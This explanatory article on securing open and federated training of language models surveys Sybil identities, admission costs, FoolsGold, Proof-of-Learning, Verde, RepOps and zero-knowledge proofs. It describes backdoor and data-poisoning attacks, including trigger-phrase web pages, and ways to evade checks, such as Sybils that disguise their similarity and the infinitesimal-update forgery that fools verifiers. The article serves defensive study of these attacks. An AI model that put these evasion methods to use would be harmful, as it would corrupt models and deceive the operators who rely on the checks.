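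The figure of a billion installations also overstates how many phones help train each model, because Google trains separate models for each language and country. Xu and colleagues estimate that the model for Portuguese in Portugal drew on only 830,000 phones. An attacker would need 83 phones to control 0.01 percent of them and 4,150 to control 0.5 percent. At $25 each, the 4,150 phones would cost about $104,000, compared with $125 million for 0.5 percent of a billion phones. The attacker would still have to get past attestation and make the phones look like Portuguese users, but the cost alone would not rule out a determined group.

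### Fake phones and real phones with fake typing

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that operators keep out fake identities, which can be much cheaper than hacked phones. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) assumes that a fake identity costs $1. In its simulation with clipping, 179 fake contributors among 3,400 honest ones cut accuracy by 1.4 points from 87.5 percent, and 1,458 cut it by 17 points. The assumed price is a poor guide to the cost of faking contributors to Gboard, where they have to pass attestation.

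An attacker could try to pass the check with an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on an ordinary computer, or with a rooted phone, whose owner has taken full control of its system software and can try to hide the changes. This objection is based on how attestation works, since Bonawitz and colleagues don't report how often it catches such devices. They do say it can't catch a "content farm" of genuine, unmodified phones producing text chosen by the attacker. Those phones pass every device check in both the old and new systems. An attacker using them is limited to data poisoning, which did little general damage in the tests but is enough for some backdoors.

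Google also compares each new model with the existing one on real users before releasing it. That should reveal serious sabotage, but it would probably miss a slightly weakened model that still beats the old one, or a backdoor whose trigger few people ever type.

All the poisoning results in this section come from simulations. Neither Google's papers on Gboard nor Shejwalkar and colleagues report a real case of someone poisoning a deployed federated system. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because under the old system Google protected users' privacy by keeping no logs of individual phones' updates, which left investigators little to examine.

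## Who may join: fake identities and admission rules from sahajBERT to CrowdGPT

Google can use Android to check whether a phone is genuine, so an attacker needs at least one phone for each fake contributor to Gboard. Operators of open training runs on the internet usually have no such check. They see network addresses and cryptographic keys, and one person can create thousands of keys in a minute.

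*The Sybil Attack* (2002), by Microsoft researcher John Douceur, named the attack in which one participant poses as many. Douceur considered systems that keep copies of a file on several strangers' computers so that no single stranger can destroy it. The copies protect the file only if the computers have different owners. He concluded that ensuring this requires a trusted authority to vouch for identities, except under conditions that a large network can't meet.

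### Why strangers can't prove they are separate

Two strangers online can directly show that they are separate only by doing something one machine couldn't do alone. Douceur suggests sending each identity a different puzzle to solve within a time limit. Each puzzle takes many guesses to solve but only one step to check.

The time limit for solving a puzzle has to be long enough for the weakest machine the operator wants to admit. A machine 50 times as fast can then solve 50 puzzles in that time and pass as 50 contributors. Harder puzzles would shrink that advantage, but they would also shut out people with ordinary computers.

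Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise, a single machine can solve a puzzle, register, and start on the next, with no limit on the identities it collects.

Recommendations from existing members don't help much. If five recommendations are enough to admit someone, an attacker with five accepted identities can admit any number of others. Even an attacker with one weak machine can gain extra identities if members test newcomers at different times. With 100 honest members and a threshold of ten recommendations, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten in turn and end up with ten identities that everyone accepts.

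These extra identities weaken every guarantee that assumes a limited share of attackers. If a rule for combining updates withstands up to 30 percent false contributors and each dishonest machine poses as ten participants, four dishonest machines among 100 would hold 40 of the 136 identities, or 29 percent. With five dishonest machines, the share would exceed 30 percent and the guarantee would no longer hold.

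Some systems rely on outside organisations to limit fake identities, although nobody chose those organisations for that purpose. An operator who allows one contributor per internet address relies on the organisations that assign addresses, and Douceur warns that a change in how they assign them can undo the protection. BOINC relies on email providers in much the same way. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers by how they addressed fake identities and found that about half either recommended certification or described the problem without solving it.

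### What an identity costs

If an operator can't prevent false identities, the next best thing is to make them expensive. Take a run the size of Covenant-72B, with 20 honest contributors who each fill one slot per round. An attacker needs 21 slots for a majority, 21 of 41. Suppose each honest contributor uses a machine that rents for $50 an hour, Cruz's estimate for the Covenant hardware. The table gives the attacker's cost under different admission rules. *Fake or Compromised?* assumed the $1 price for a fake account, and the length of the trial period and the size of the deposit are made up for the example.

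| To get a slot, a newcomer must | Cost of 21 slots | Whom the rule keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| create a key | almost nothing | nobody |
| have a verified account | $21 | people who can't or won't open one |
| pass a one-hour hardware test | $1,050 | anyone without a data-centre machine |
| do a day of honest work first | $25,200 | people who can't work a day on trial |
| lock up a $1,000 deposit | $21,000, refundable | people without the money to spare |
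| get a person's approval | no fixed price | strangers with nobody to vouch for them |

Because attackers can rent machines, the hardware test is weaker than Douceur's argument implies. Renting 21 machines for one hour costs as much as renting one machine for 21 hours, so testing everyone at once doesn't raise the price and only stops an attacker who can't get enough machines. The attacker can return them all after the test, because making up an update takes no computing. The attacker has to keep paying only if the operator keeps checking the work, in which case 21 slots cost $25,200 a day.

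A day of honest work gives the operator something useful, but *SybilGuard*, a paper on defending networks against fake (Sybil) identities, points out that these identities can attack later, as a trusted BOINC host could, and that the damage is typically much larger than their earlier contribution. *SybilGuard* uses social networks instead. An attacker can create any number of identities but can persuade only a few real people to trust them, so a large group with few links to everyone else is suspicious. This method is of little use in a training run whose members have never met.

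An attacker who deposits $21,000 for a month loses only about $90 in interest, at 5 percent a year, unless somebody proves the cheating. The risk of losing the deposit is a reasonable deterrent against invented updates but a poor one against a backdoor nobody finds. Registration fees, which Bittensor charges, don't depend on proof because they are never refunded.

The example also overstates what many attackers need. Attackers have planted backdoors on rare inputs by controlling only 0.5 to 1 percent of contributors, and in a run with 20 honest contributors, one fake identity makes up nearly 5 percent. That identity costs one twenty-first of the figures in the table. Making identities more expensive protects an operator against being outvoted, but in a small run it does little against one determined saboteur.

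### FoolsGold: looking for contributors who are too alike

If identities are easy to create, the operator can still try to identify which ones the same participant controls. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) assume that Sybils working towards one goal send updates that resemble each other more than those of honest participants do.

One or two attackers can corrupt a model when few honest contributors hold the data being targeted. In one experiment, ten honest contributors each held all the training images of a different handwritten digit, and the attackers relabelled 1s as 7s. The finished model read 36 percent of 1s as 7s with one attacker and 96 percent with two, because only one honest contributor had correctly labelled 1s.

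Their defence, FoolsGold, adds up each contributor's past updates and measures the cosine similarity of every pair of totals. Each contributor's weight in the average is 1 minus its highest similarity with anyone else. The server then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1 and pushes them towards 0 or 1. With the standard setting, a weight below 0.38 becomes 0 and one above 0.62 becomes 1. Without this step, 990 Sybils with a weight of 0.01 each would together count for about as much as ten honest contributors. A further correction protects honest contributors who resemble a group of Sybils.

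FoolsGold withstood that attack with 990 Sybils against ten honest contributors, and the model stayed accurate. No rule that needs an honest majority could do this. In a smaller test, MultiKrum failed once Sybils made up more than a third of the contributors, even though Fung and colleagues had given it the number of Sybils.

FoolsGold does worst against a lone attacker, because there are no other attackers whose updates resemble its own. Fung and colleagues suggest combining FoolsGold with MultiKrum set to expect a single attacker. In their test, the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five Sybils at the same time.

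Sybils can also make their updates look different from each other. If two of them want to send (1, 0), one can send (1, 3) and the other (1, −3). The sum is still (2, 0), but the cosine similarity falls from 1 to −0.8. Fung and colleagues counter this by comparing only the weights that matter most to the model's output, where noise would spoil the attack. On handwritten digits, this worked when the server compared less than a tenth of the weights, but when it compared only a hundredth, honest contributors began to look like colluders and accuracy dropped.

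A more patient attacker has its Sybils calculate how similar their updates are to one another and send poisoned updates only when the similarity is low. At the strictest reported setting, the attacker needed at least ten Sybils for each honest contributor whose data opposed the attack, which is no obstacle if identities are free.

It is less clear what happens when honest contributors have similar data. Fung and colleagues tested several data mixtures, including one where everyone drew examples from the same pool, and the attack never succeeded more than 1 percent of the time. But their standard set-up compared updates from single rounds instead of running totals, and totals make honest contributors look more alike. Suppose each honest update has a shared part of length 1 and a random part of length 3. Two updates from the same round have a similarity of about 0.1. After 100 rounds the random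 parts have largely cancelled, and the totals have a similarity of 0.92.

This is harmless while all contributors are equally similar, because the rescaling brings every weight back up to 1. But if one attacker sends something different, the attacker keeps a weight near 1 while the honest contributors drop to about 0.08. The server then sets those low weights to 0, so only the attacker trains the model.

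A similar pattern appears in graph neural networks, which learn from networks of connected points such as molecules. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) tested backdoors in these models. With one malicious contributor, the model became worse at its ordinary task, which the paper attributes to FoolsGold giving the attacker more weight than the honest contributors. When there were several attackers, their updates differed too much from each other for FoolsGold to identify them.

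FoolsGold fits federated learning, where everyone's data is different, better than an open language-model run where contributors share one collection of text. It also has to read every update, which secure aggregation prevents, and compare every pair, which means 21 million comparisons per round with 6,500 phones. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) criticises this growth and adapts the idea to networks without a central server. With 20 contributors there are only 190 pairs, so searching for near-identical updates takes little compute and can reveal copying, which Gauntlet also looks for.

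### Volunteers who signed in

The researchers behind Hivemind, a software library for training over the internet, organised some of the first volunteer runs for large models. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021) reports that 40 volunteers trained sahajBERT, a Bengali language model competitive with models trained on hundreds of data-centre processors. In another project that year, the organisers invited anyone to help train an image generator similar to OpenAI's DALL-E.

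The sahajBERT volunteers signed in with accounts at Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, so the organisers could block an account if something went wrong. But these accounts are free, so requiring one stops Sybils only if someone checks who is behind each account. That is manageable with 40 volunteers from one language community and much harder with 40,000. The volunteers also had little reason to cheat because they were unpaid.

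### Newcomers who have to work first

Several of the same researchers then tried to do without trusted people. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) presents a protocol with no central server, in which contributors check each other.

Before anyone combines the gradients, each contributor publishes a hash of their gradient, a short code that changes if the data changes, so nobody can swap the gradient later. The contributors then divide the work of combining, each handling a different part of the gradient with a rule that limits how far any single update can pull the result. Next, the group together generates a random number that no member can predict or control, and uses it to pick a few contributors as validators. Instead of training, a validator recomputes another contributor's gradient and accuses that contributor if the result doesn't match the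 published hash. Everyone else repeats the calculation and bans whichever of the two was wrong, the accuser or the accused.

A cheater can also tamper with the part it combines. To catch this, the protocol uses the same random number to turn each participant's share of the result into a single figure, and these figures must add up to zero. The random number comes only after the results are fixed, so a cheater can't prepare an error that cancels out.

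Gorbunov and colleagues tested the protocol with 16 contributors, seven of them malicious, training an image classifier. The attackers worked honestly for 1,000 steps and then all attacked at once, as *SybilGuard* warns they might. The model recovered from every attack with one validator per step, except A Little Is Enough, which required two validators, or an eighth of the total computing. The group usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. If one validator checks one random contributor per step and malicious validators keep quiet, finding seven attackers who cheat every time should take about 37 steps on average, so the result is consistent with random checking. In a larger test, some attacks raised a language model's loss, but the model then recovered in much less time than training from scratch would have taken.

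The guarantee holds only while fewer than half the contributors are malicious, and in the basic protocol the list of contributors can only get shorter. To let people join midway, Gorbunov and colleagues require each newcomer to prove that it has honestly computed enough gradients over many consecutive steps before its updates count. A party with a thousand identities has to do a thousand newcomers' work, so its influence depends on its computing power rather than its number of identities.

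In the cost example, this is the row with a day of honest work, except that the checks continue after admission. An attacker who returned the rented machines and sent invented updates would be banned at the first honest check and would have to repeat the trial work under a new name. This is the main advantage over a one-time hardware test.

Gorbunov and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, and their main experiments use a fixed group, so those experiments don't show how it performs. The rule also can't stop someone who has more computing power than all the honest volunteers combined. Comparing hashes fails if two honest machines round differently, so a run on volunteers' mixed hardware would need either a comparison that tolerates small differences or software that makes every machine round the same way.

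### Runs that chose their contributors

The larger runs that followed did not rely on such checks to keep strangers honest. INTELLECT-1, in 2024, used up to 14 machines at a time, spread across the United States, Europe and Asia according to The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents*. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, people could contribute only by renting H100 processors that Prime Intellect had selected, through the company's platform, for about $20 an hour. Prime Intellect said contributors should later be able to use their own hardware.

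An attacker with 15 machines would have outnumbered the other 14. Renting them would have cost $300 an hour if the $20 hourly price was for a machine with eight processors, or $2,400 if it was for one processor. Neither sum would stop a serious attacker. The protection came from the company's control over who took part and on which machines. A contributor who only paid the rent would have had much less chance to alter an update than one with a machine at home.

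Psyche, a network by the AI company Nous Research, was meant to be more open. The company's *Democratizing AI* describes a coordinator, a program on the Solana blockchain that stores the list of contributors and the state of the run. The coordinator also supplies the random numbers that decide who trains on which data and who serves as a witness.

To keep their reports of which results have arrived short, witnesses use a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. For each result, a few hash functions pick positions in the row, and the witness sets those bits to 1. If any of a result's bits is still 0, the result is missing. If all are 1, it almost certainly arrived, though other results may have set the same bits by chance. When too few witnesses report, the run stops training and saves the model.

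Nous Research says that witnesses check whether contributors are active and whether their work is correct. A Bloom filter can only check activity, because a made-up result sets its bits just as a genuine one does.

To check correctness, Nous Research plans to give some data to two contributors and compare their results, as BOINC does. Rounding and Psyche's compression of updates make exact comparison difficult. Each contributor sends only the largest components of its update, and since the copies of the model differ slightly, two honest contributors may choose different ones. If one sends components 3, 8, 15 and 20 and the other sends 3, 8, 15 and 27, they agree on three of the five that appear in either list. This ratio, 0.6, is the Jaccard index. It does not reflect order or size, so Nous Research would combine it with two other measures, one that adds up the differences in value and one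 that counts the positions where the results differ.

Someone still has to decide how much difference is acceptable. A strict limit rejects honest contributors, while a loose one lets an attacker push the model a little in every round, as in the A Little Is Enough attack. Nous Research says experiments are needed to find out how far an attacker could get this way, and calls practical verification "still an open problem".

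Psyche's compression may incidentally help. In one mode, contributors send only the sign of each component, not its size. In the one-weight example, Chloe's −126 would become a minus sign that counts no more than anyone else's. That should prevent model replacement by one huge update, but not stop an attacker who pushes in the same direction every round.

Psyche's roadmap starts with a permissioned test network and opens it up later. Its first large run, Consilience, took only approved contributors. Nous Research planned to train the model on 20 trillion tokens, and the run reached 1.2 trillion. Witnesses are part of every training step, but the run relied on approval in place of the unfinished checks. By 2026, other projects had opened their runs to strangers. Gauntlet scored the updates in Covenant-72B, and Agora's Authorizer checked software in Pluralis-8B.

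### CrowdGPT

CrowdGPT is closer to SETI@home than to these projects. It asks volunteers to train a small language model together on their own computers. In December 2026, it drew so many volunteers that its servers crashed.

According to its model card, CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* starts from random weights. The project publishes a checksum for each weight file so volunteers can check that nobody has altered their download. It also gives the random seed, 42, so anyone with the same software should be able to reproduce the starting weights and confirm that the operator hasn't hidden anything in them.

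Both measures protect volunteers from bad files, but they don't protect the model from bad volunteers. The card lists no limit on the size of an update, no repetition of volunteers' work, no scoring of results and no conditions for joining. The software may contain checks that the card leaves out, and the card isn't kept up to date in other respects. It gives the model's size as both 502 million parameters, which fits the file sizes, and 658 million, which matches the sum of the layer sizes it lists.

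If the server averages whatever it receives, a single volunteer could ruin the model, as Chloe did with her −126. Open entry also makes a sudden rush of new accounts hard to interpret, because thousands of new volunteers and one person with thousands of identities can look the same to the server.

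## Checking that training was done: Proof-of-Learning and Verde

An operator can check contributors' work without knowing who they are. The surest way is to repeat the training and compare the results, but then the operator might as well have done all the training itself. Researchers have therefore looked for ways that take less computation to convince someone who did not run a training step that a contributor ran it as specified.

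Most of this research concerns a customer who pays one outside company to train or adapt a whole model. The customer is the operator and the company is the only contributor, but the same methods could check one contributor's share of a joint run.

### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) proposes that the contributor keep a training log containing the weights at regular intervals, the list of examples used in each step, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The hashes stop the contributor from swapping in different data later.

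The verifier first tests whether the starting weights look random, because a thief could otherwise claim that a stolen model's weights were the random initialization. It then picks some of the logged intervals, loads the weights from the beginning of each one and trains on the listed examples. An interval passes if the distance between the resulting weights and those logged at its end is below a set tolerance.

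In one experiment by Jia and colleagues, an image classifier went through its data 200 times, with 390 steps in each pass. If the log holds the weights after every tenth step and the verifier repeats five intervals per pass, it recomputes 50 of every 390 steps, or about 13 percent. The researchers suggested repeating the intervals in which the weights changed most, because honest training usually moves in small steps, while a forger has to make a large jump somewhere to reach the final weights.

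The tolerance is necessary because even an honest rerun doesn't reproduce the same weights. Jia and colleagues retrained the classifier from the same starting weights, with the same examples in the same order. They measured the distance between the repeated and original weights as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. It was about 0.1 percent for single steps and about 96 percent for the whole run, so the repeated run ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. The verifier therefore has to check short intervals instead of comparing only the final models.

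### Passing the check without training

In the one-weight example, suppose Chloe has stolen a finished model whose weight is 2 and wants a log showing that she trained it from 5. She writes down 1,000 intervals that each move the weight 0.003 closer to 2, so the log begins 5, 4.997, 4.994. She also claims a learning rate of one billionth. When the verifier trains from 5 at that rate, the weight barely moves. The logged value of 4.997 is only 0.003 away, within the tolerance of 0.01, so the interval passes. The other 999 pass in the same way, even though Chloe never calculated a gradient.

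*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) calls this the infinitesimal update attack. Fang, Cao and colleagues, who attacked Krum, are a different group. The attack fooled a verifier that checked every training interval for two image classifiers. Forging an interval took less computation than running the model once, and the examples in the log could be random. A stricter tolerance would leave less room for the attack, but it would also reject honest contributors whose hardware rounds differently.

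An earlier attack, described by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, exploited the tolerance less efficiently. It altered the training images slightly until training on them hardly changed the model. Fang and colleagues found that, on one task, this worked only with intervals of 100 steps and a tolerance that let the model differ by 10 percent. It failed when they cut both by a factor of ten.

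A second weakness is that the verifier checks the intervals with the largest changes. A forger can train honestly for just five intervals per pass, using a high learning rate so that their changes are the largest, and make up the rest. In the example above, that is 50 steps out of 390, as much work as the verifier does. When Fang and colleagues tried this, the verifier always picked the honest intervals.

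All seven people who wrote the original paper also worked on the one that broke it. They suggest a tolerance that shrinks as the move gets smaller. Chloe's logged move is 0.003 and the verifier's is almost zero, so if the tolerance is the smaller of the two, the forged interval fails the check. This stopped every attack known at the time. But they conclude that nobody can yet prove such a check secure, because researchers don't understand well enough how small errors affect training.

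### Choosing intervals at random

A forger can't prepare for the check if the verifier chooses the intervals at random after the log is final. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the contributor seals its records with a hash chain before the auditor picks which steps to check. The auditor picks some at random from the whole run and others from the steps with unusual losses or update sizes.

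Looking for unusual steps works only for some kinds of cheating. In 200-step runs of a 7-billion-weight model, the group of unusual steps contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, the method cut audit time by 49 and 67 percent in two tests with altered learning rates. When the skipped updates all fell outside the unusual group, the audit took 38 percent longer than a purely random one.

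As with Sarmenta's secret checks, a contributor who cheats rarely is harder to catch. If an auditor checks 10 steps out of 200, the chance of catching at least one bad step is 41 percent when ten are bad, but only 5 percent when one is. A deposit can still deter a cheat who only wants to save money. If skipping a step saves $100 and the chance of detection is 5 percent, any deposit above $2,000 makes skipping unprofitable on average. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) relies on this kind of reasoning and assumes that attackers are rational, but someone who wants to insert one harmful step may not care about losing the deposit.

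*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines random checks with a different tolerance. It compares gradients instead of weights, because later processing can shrink a false gradient's effect on the weights. It examines the whole distribution of differences, since a single total can hide a large change in a few places. It sets the limits beforehand by running the same honest training on different processors.

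Su and colleagues then tested attackers who knew the limits and stayed just inside them. These attackers got past Proof-of-Learning even when its log covered every step, but none changed the model's behaviour in the way they wanted under OVIG. OVIG adds 14.3 percent to the computation. Its security depends on an honest majority in the checking committee, so fake identities remain a danger. The result covers only the attacks that Su and colleagues tried, and Jia and colleagues had similar evidence for Proof-of-Learning in 2021.

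### Verde: finding the first disagreement

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a system from the company Gensyn, gives the same job to two or more contributors and expects identical results, with no tolerance for differences. If the results match, the operator accepts them. If they differ, a referee works out who is wrong. The referee can be the operator's own modest computer, because it has to recompute only one operation.

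Verde adapts an older method called refereed delegation, which relies on the fact that if two computations start the same and end differently, they must diverge at some step. Suppose Ana and Chloe run the same 1,000 training steps and report different final weights. The referee asks both for a hash of their weights after step 500. If the hashes match, the runs diverged later. If they differ, the runs diverged by step 500. Each further comparison halves the remaining range. The table shows the search when Chloe first departed from the correct training at step 618.

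| Comparison | Hashes after step | Result | Steps still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | match | 501–1,000 |
| 2 | 750 | differ | 501–750 |
| 3 | 625 | differ | 501–625 |
| 4 | 562 | match | 563–625 |
| 5 | 593 | match | 594–625 |
| 6 | 609 | match | 610–625 |
| 7 | 617 | match | 618–625 |
| 8 | 621 | differ | 618–621 |
| 9 | 619 | differ | 618–619 |
| 10 | 618 | differ | 618 |

Ten comparisons are enough for up to 1,024 steps because each one halves the number of steps left to search. A million steps would take twenty. Sending false hashes during the search doesn't help Chloe, because the search still ends at a step where she and Ana claim the same starting weights and different results, and at most one of them can be right.

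Hashing a large model after every step takes too long. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds per hash for a model with 8 billion weights. Verde's contributors therefore save only a few checkpoints during training and send all their hashes at once. They then rerun the disputed stretch with more closely spaced checkpoints. With ten checkpoints at a time, the referee would narrow the dispute to steps 601–700, then to 611–620, then to step 618, and Ana and Chloe would each rerun 110 steps. Saving more checkpoints shortens the reruns but takes more storage. With 100 at a time, the contributors rerun only about 1 percent of the training, but the checkpoints of the 8-billion-weight model take up a few terabytes.

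The referee could now repeat step 618, but for a large model even one step needs a lot of memory. Verde therefore also searches within the step. In the one-weight example, suppose the weight is 5 and the best value for the current data is 1. The step has three operations. The first is 5 − 1 = 4, which gives the gradient. The second is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, and the third is 5 − 0.4 = 4.6. Chloe reports 0.7 for the second operation and 4.3 for the third. Her hashes match Ana's up to the first operation and differ at the second. Both agree that the second operation's inputs were 4 and 0.1, so the referee does one multiplication and finds that Chloe is wrong.

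In a real model, the operations are mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. Chloe could also claim that the step called for a different operation, and the referee can check this against the operator's description of the model. If she claims that the inputs were different, each contributor has to show that its input is among the values they had already agreed on. To let them show this, Verde uses a Merkle tree, which hashes values in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. A contributor can then prove that a value is in the tree by sending a short chain of hashes. The referee's work takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

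With Verde, one honest contributor is enough for the correct result to be accepted, however many others lie. In the BOINC example with 10 percent colluders, about 2.8 percent of tasks ended with false results. With Verde, two colluders can't outvote an honest contributor, so false results are accepted only in the 1 percent of tasks where both chosen contributors collude and no dispute arises.

That share rises quickly if one party can buy a majority of the places in a run. An attacker with 21 of 41 places would control both members of about a quarter of randomly chosen pairs. Arun and colleagues say that using Verde in practice would require many contributors who are unlikely to collude, and some way to pay them for taking part in disputes.

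The method also uses at least twice the computing power. In a run with 320 workers, full replication would leave only 160 to train while the others repeated their work, according to *SENTINEL* (2026). INTELLECT-2 could use a lighter check called TOPLOC because it had outsiders generate text instead of computing updates.

### Why two honest machines disagree

Verde compares exact results, so it works only if honest machines' results match to the last digit. Normally they don't, because computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

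A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of threads. Different types of GPU split it differently and have different memory delays, both of which change the order of the additions. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) showed that one type of GPU could repeat its own training exactly, but that these differences caused three types to produce different models from the same random seed and software.

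If Ana and Ben had different GPUs, they could end up in a Verde dispute even though neither had cheated, and the referee would find against at least one of them. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that makes different processors add numbers in the same order. When RepOps multiplies two tables, each entry in the result is a sum of products. The processor can work on many entries at once, but it must add the products within each entry in a fixed order.

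This leaves part of the processor idle. The table shows how much longer each task took with RepOps than with ordinary software. DistilBERT is a small language model with 66 million weights, and the two Llama models have about 1 billion and 8 billion.

| Processor | Model | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4 | DistilBERT | 74% | 258% |
| T4 | Llama, 1 billion | 218% | 374% |
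| A100, 40 GB | DistilBERT | 84% | 312% |
| A100, 40 GB | Llama, 1 billion | 58% | 67% |
| A100, 80 GB | Llama, 8 billion | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The slowdown applies to both contributors doing the same work. Together they use about 3.3 times (2 × 1.67) the computing time of one contributor with ordinary software in the best training result, and about 9.5 times in the worst.

RepOps as tested in 2025 is also too limited for most open training runs. It works on one GPU per contributor, while each Covenant-72B contributor had at least eight. It supports only 32-bit numbers, while large models usually train with shorter ones to save time and memory. Xia and colleagues have since replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly with 16-bit numbers, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

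*TAO* (2025) keeps the search for the first disagreement but sets an error tolerance for each operation instead of requiring exact matches. This would let contributors use ordinary software on different hardware. A tolerance on one operation still leaves some room to cheat, but it should leave much less than a tolerance on ten training steps.

### Calling in an auditor only when needed

Srivastava and colleagues have only one contributor do the training at first, so honest work isn't always done twice. If the operator later becomes suspicious, it asks an auditor to repeat the whole training. The contributor and auditor then compare hashes in a Merkle tree to find the first step where their results differ, as in the table above. This is called optimistic verification because the operator accepts the result unless someone challenges it.

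The contributor and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most differences between their results. But two machines can still get values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, 2.4999 and 2.5001 round to 2 and 3 as whole numbers. The contributor therefore records which way it rounded in such borderline cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

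With this method, three types of Nvidia GPU produced exactly the same models. The contributor's training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The largest model tested was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, fine-tuned on Shakespeare, though Arun and colleagues describe it as the version with 1.5 billion. The contributor had to store about 20 megabytes of rounding records per step, although the auditor needed only around 20 of the recorded rounding choices.

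A dishonest contributor could use the borderline cases to steer the result slightly. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this does not give enough freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, because the training data and settings are fixed, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

At least one auditor has to be honest, and the operator has to request an audit. An operator may do so after noticing that the model has become worse, but a backdoor doesn't cause a noticeable decline. Random audits like OVIG's don't require the operator to suspect a problem first.

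### Cryptographic proofs

A contributor could instead send a zero-knowledge proof that it did the training correctly. RoFL uses such proofs to show that a hidden update is small, but this proof would have to cover the whole training calculation. The operator wouldn't need an honest auditor or a second contributor, and the contributor could keep its data and weights secret.

The drawback is that the proof is slow to produce. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing it takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work itself. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than running a finished model because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the last. The Kaizen system takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that speed, 1,000 steps would take more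 than ten days.

Newer systems are faster. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) cite a 2025 system that takes less than a second per update for 10 million weights, but they still consider it too slow. If its time grew in proportion to the number of weights, it would take up to two hours per step for a model the size of Covenant-72B. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves every part of a LoRA fine-tuning step for language models.

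Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model, so *zkLLMPoT* proves the model's loss on test text instead. The contributor first commits to the finished weights. The auditor then chooses the text, and the contributor proves the loss. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof can show that the model is as good as the contributor claims, but not how the contributor trained it.

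Liu and Sharma leave most of the checking to the contributor's own machine. At every step, a protected program records a short fingerprint of the weights and hashes of the data. It also replays a few randomly chosen steps. Anyone can check the resulting record with little computation. For a model with 2 billion weights, this slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19. Liu and Sharma assume that the contributor can't tamper with the protected program, even though it runs on hardware the contributor controls. A determined attacker may be able to, so the method is better suited to research groups that want to document their training than to runs open to anonymous strangers.

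The table compares the methods by what each assumes and the largest model in the tests.

| Method | Who repeats the training | What has to be true | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Learning | a verifier, in part | no cheat stays within the tolerance | an image model with about 23 million weights |
| Srivastava and colleagues | an auditor, in full, if challenged | one auditor is honest | 117 million |
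| Verde | a second contributor, in full | one contributor is honest | 1 billion (8 billion for fine-tuning) |
| ReplayAudit | an auditor, at random | the auditor is honest and the draw unpredictable | 7 billion (fine-tuning) |
| Training Witnesses | the contributor's machine, at random | nobody can tamper with the protected program | 2 billion |
| Cryptographic proof of every step | nobody | the cryptography is secure | 10 million (larger for LoRA fine-tuning) |

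### Correct training on harmful data

Suppose an attacker publishes a few hundred web pages that contain a trigger phrase followed by the behaviour the attacker wants, and the operator collects them with the rest of its training text. Ana and Ben train on this text as instructed, so their hashes match and there is no dispute for Verde to resolve. A cryptographic proof of this training would also be valid. Both methods verify that a contributor ran the specified program on the specified data, which here include the attack. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude such harmful data from what their audit should catch.

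Checking the work still helps in an open run if the operator assigns the text. If Chloe trains on her own doctored examples, or multiplies her update as in the model-replacement attack, her result won't match the one obtained by repeating the assigned work honestly. She would have to get her examples into the shared text beforehand, where the operator has a chance to find them.

In federated learning, participants train on their own data instead of assigned text. A hospital that has altered its records can train on them correctly and send a valid zero-knowledge proof of the training. The proof keeps the records private, so nobody could inspect them for tampering.

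Training Witnesses lets a verifier check whether a particular example was used in training. This can reveal that a contributor trained on test questions, or confirm that it left out a page already known to be harmful. But the verifier has to know which example to check, and an attacker won't reveal the doctored ones. Liang and colleagues' proof could cover a safety test on the finished model, but the test would probably miss a hidden trigger, as the server's tests did in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

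## INTELLECT-2: checking outsiders' work in reinforcement learning

In Prime Intellect's 2025 INTELLECT-2 run, outsiders' machines generated answers to maths and coding problems, and the company's own machines computed every update from those answers. Outsiders did no training steps, so Prime Intellect did not have to repeat them.

This division of labour suits reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe a run that started from QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights that reasons at length before it answers. Outsiders wrote the answers, which took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, so they did roughly 80 percent of the computation.

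In each round, the company sent out the current weights, a 62-gigabyte download that took 14 minutes on average. Contributors used them to generate 16 answers to each of 256 problems, and the company's machines trained on these 4,096 answers. Contributors kept generating answers with slightly older weights while the next set downloaded. In tests on a smaller model, training on answers from weights four steps old worked as well as training on fresh ones.

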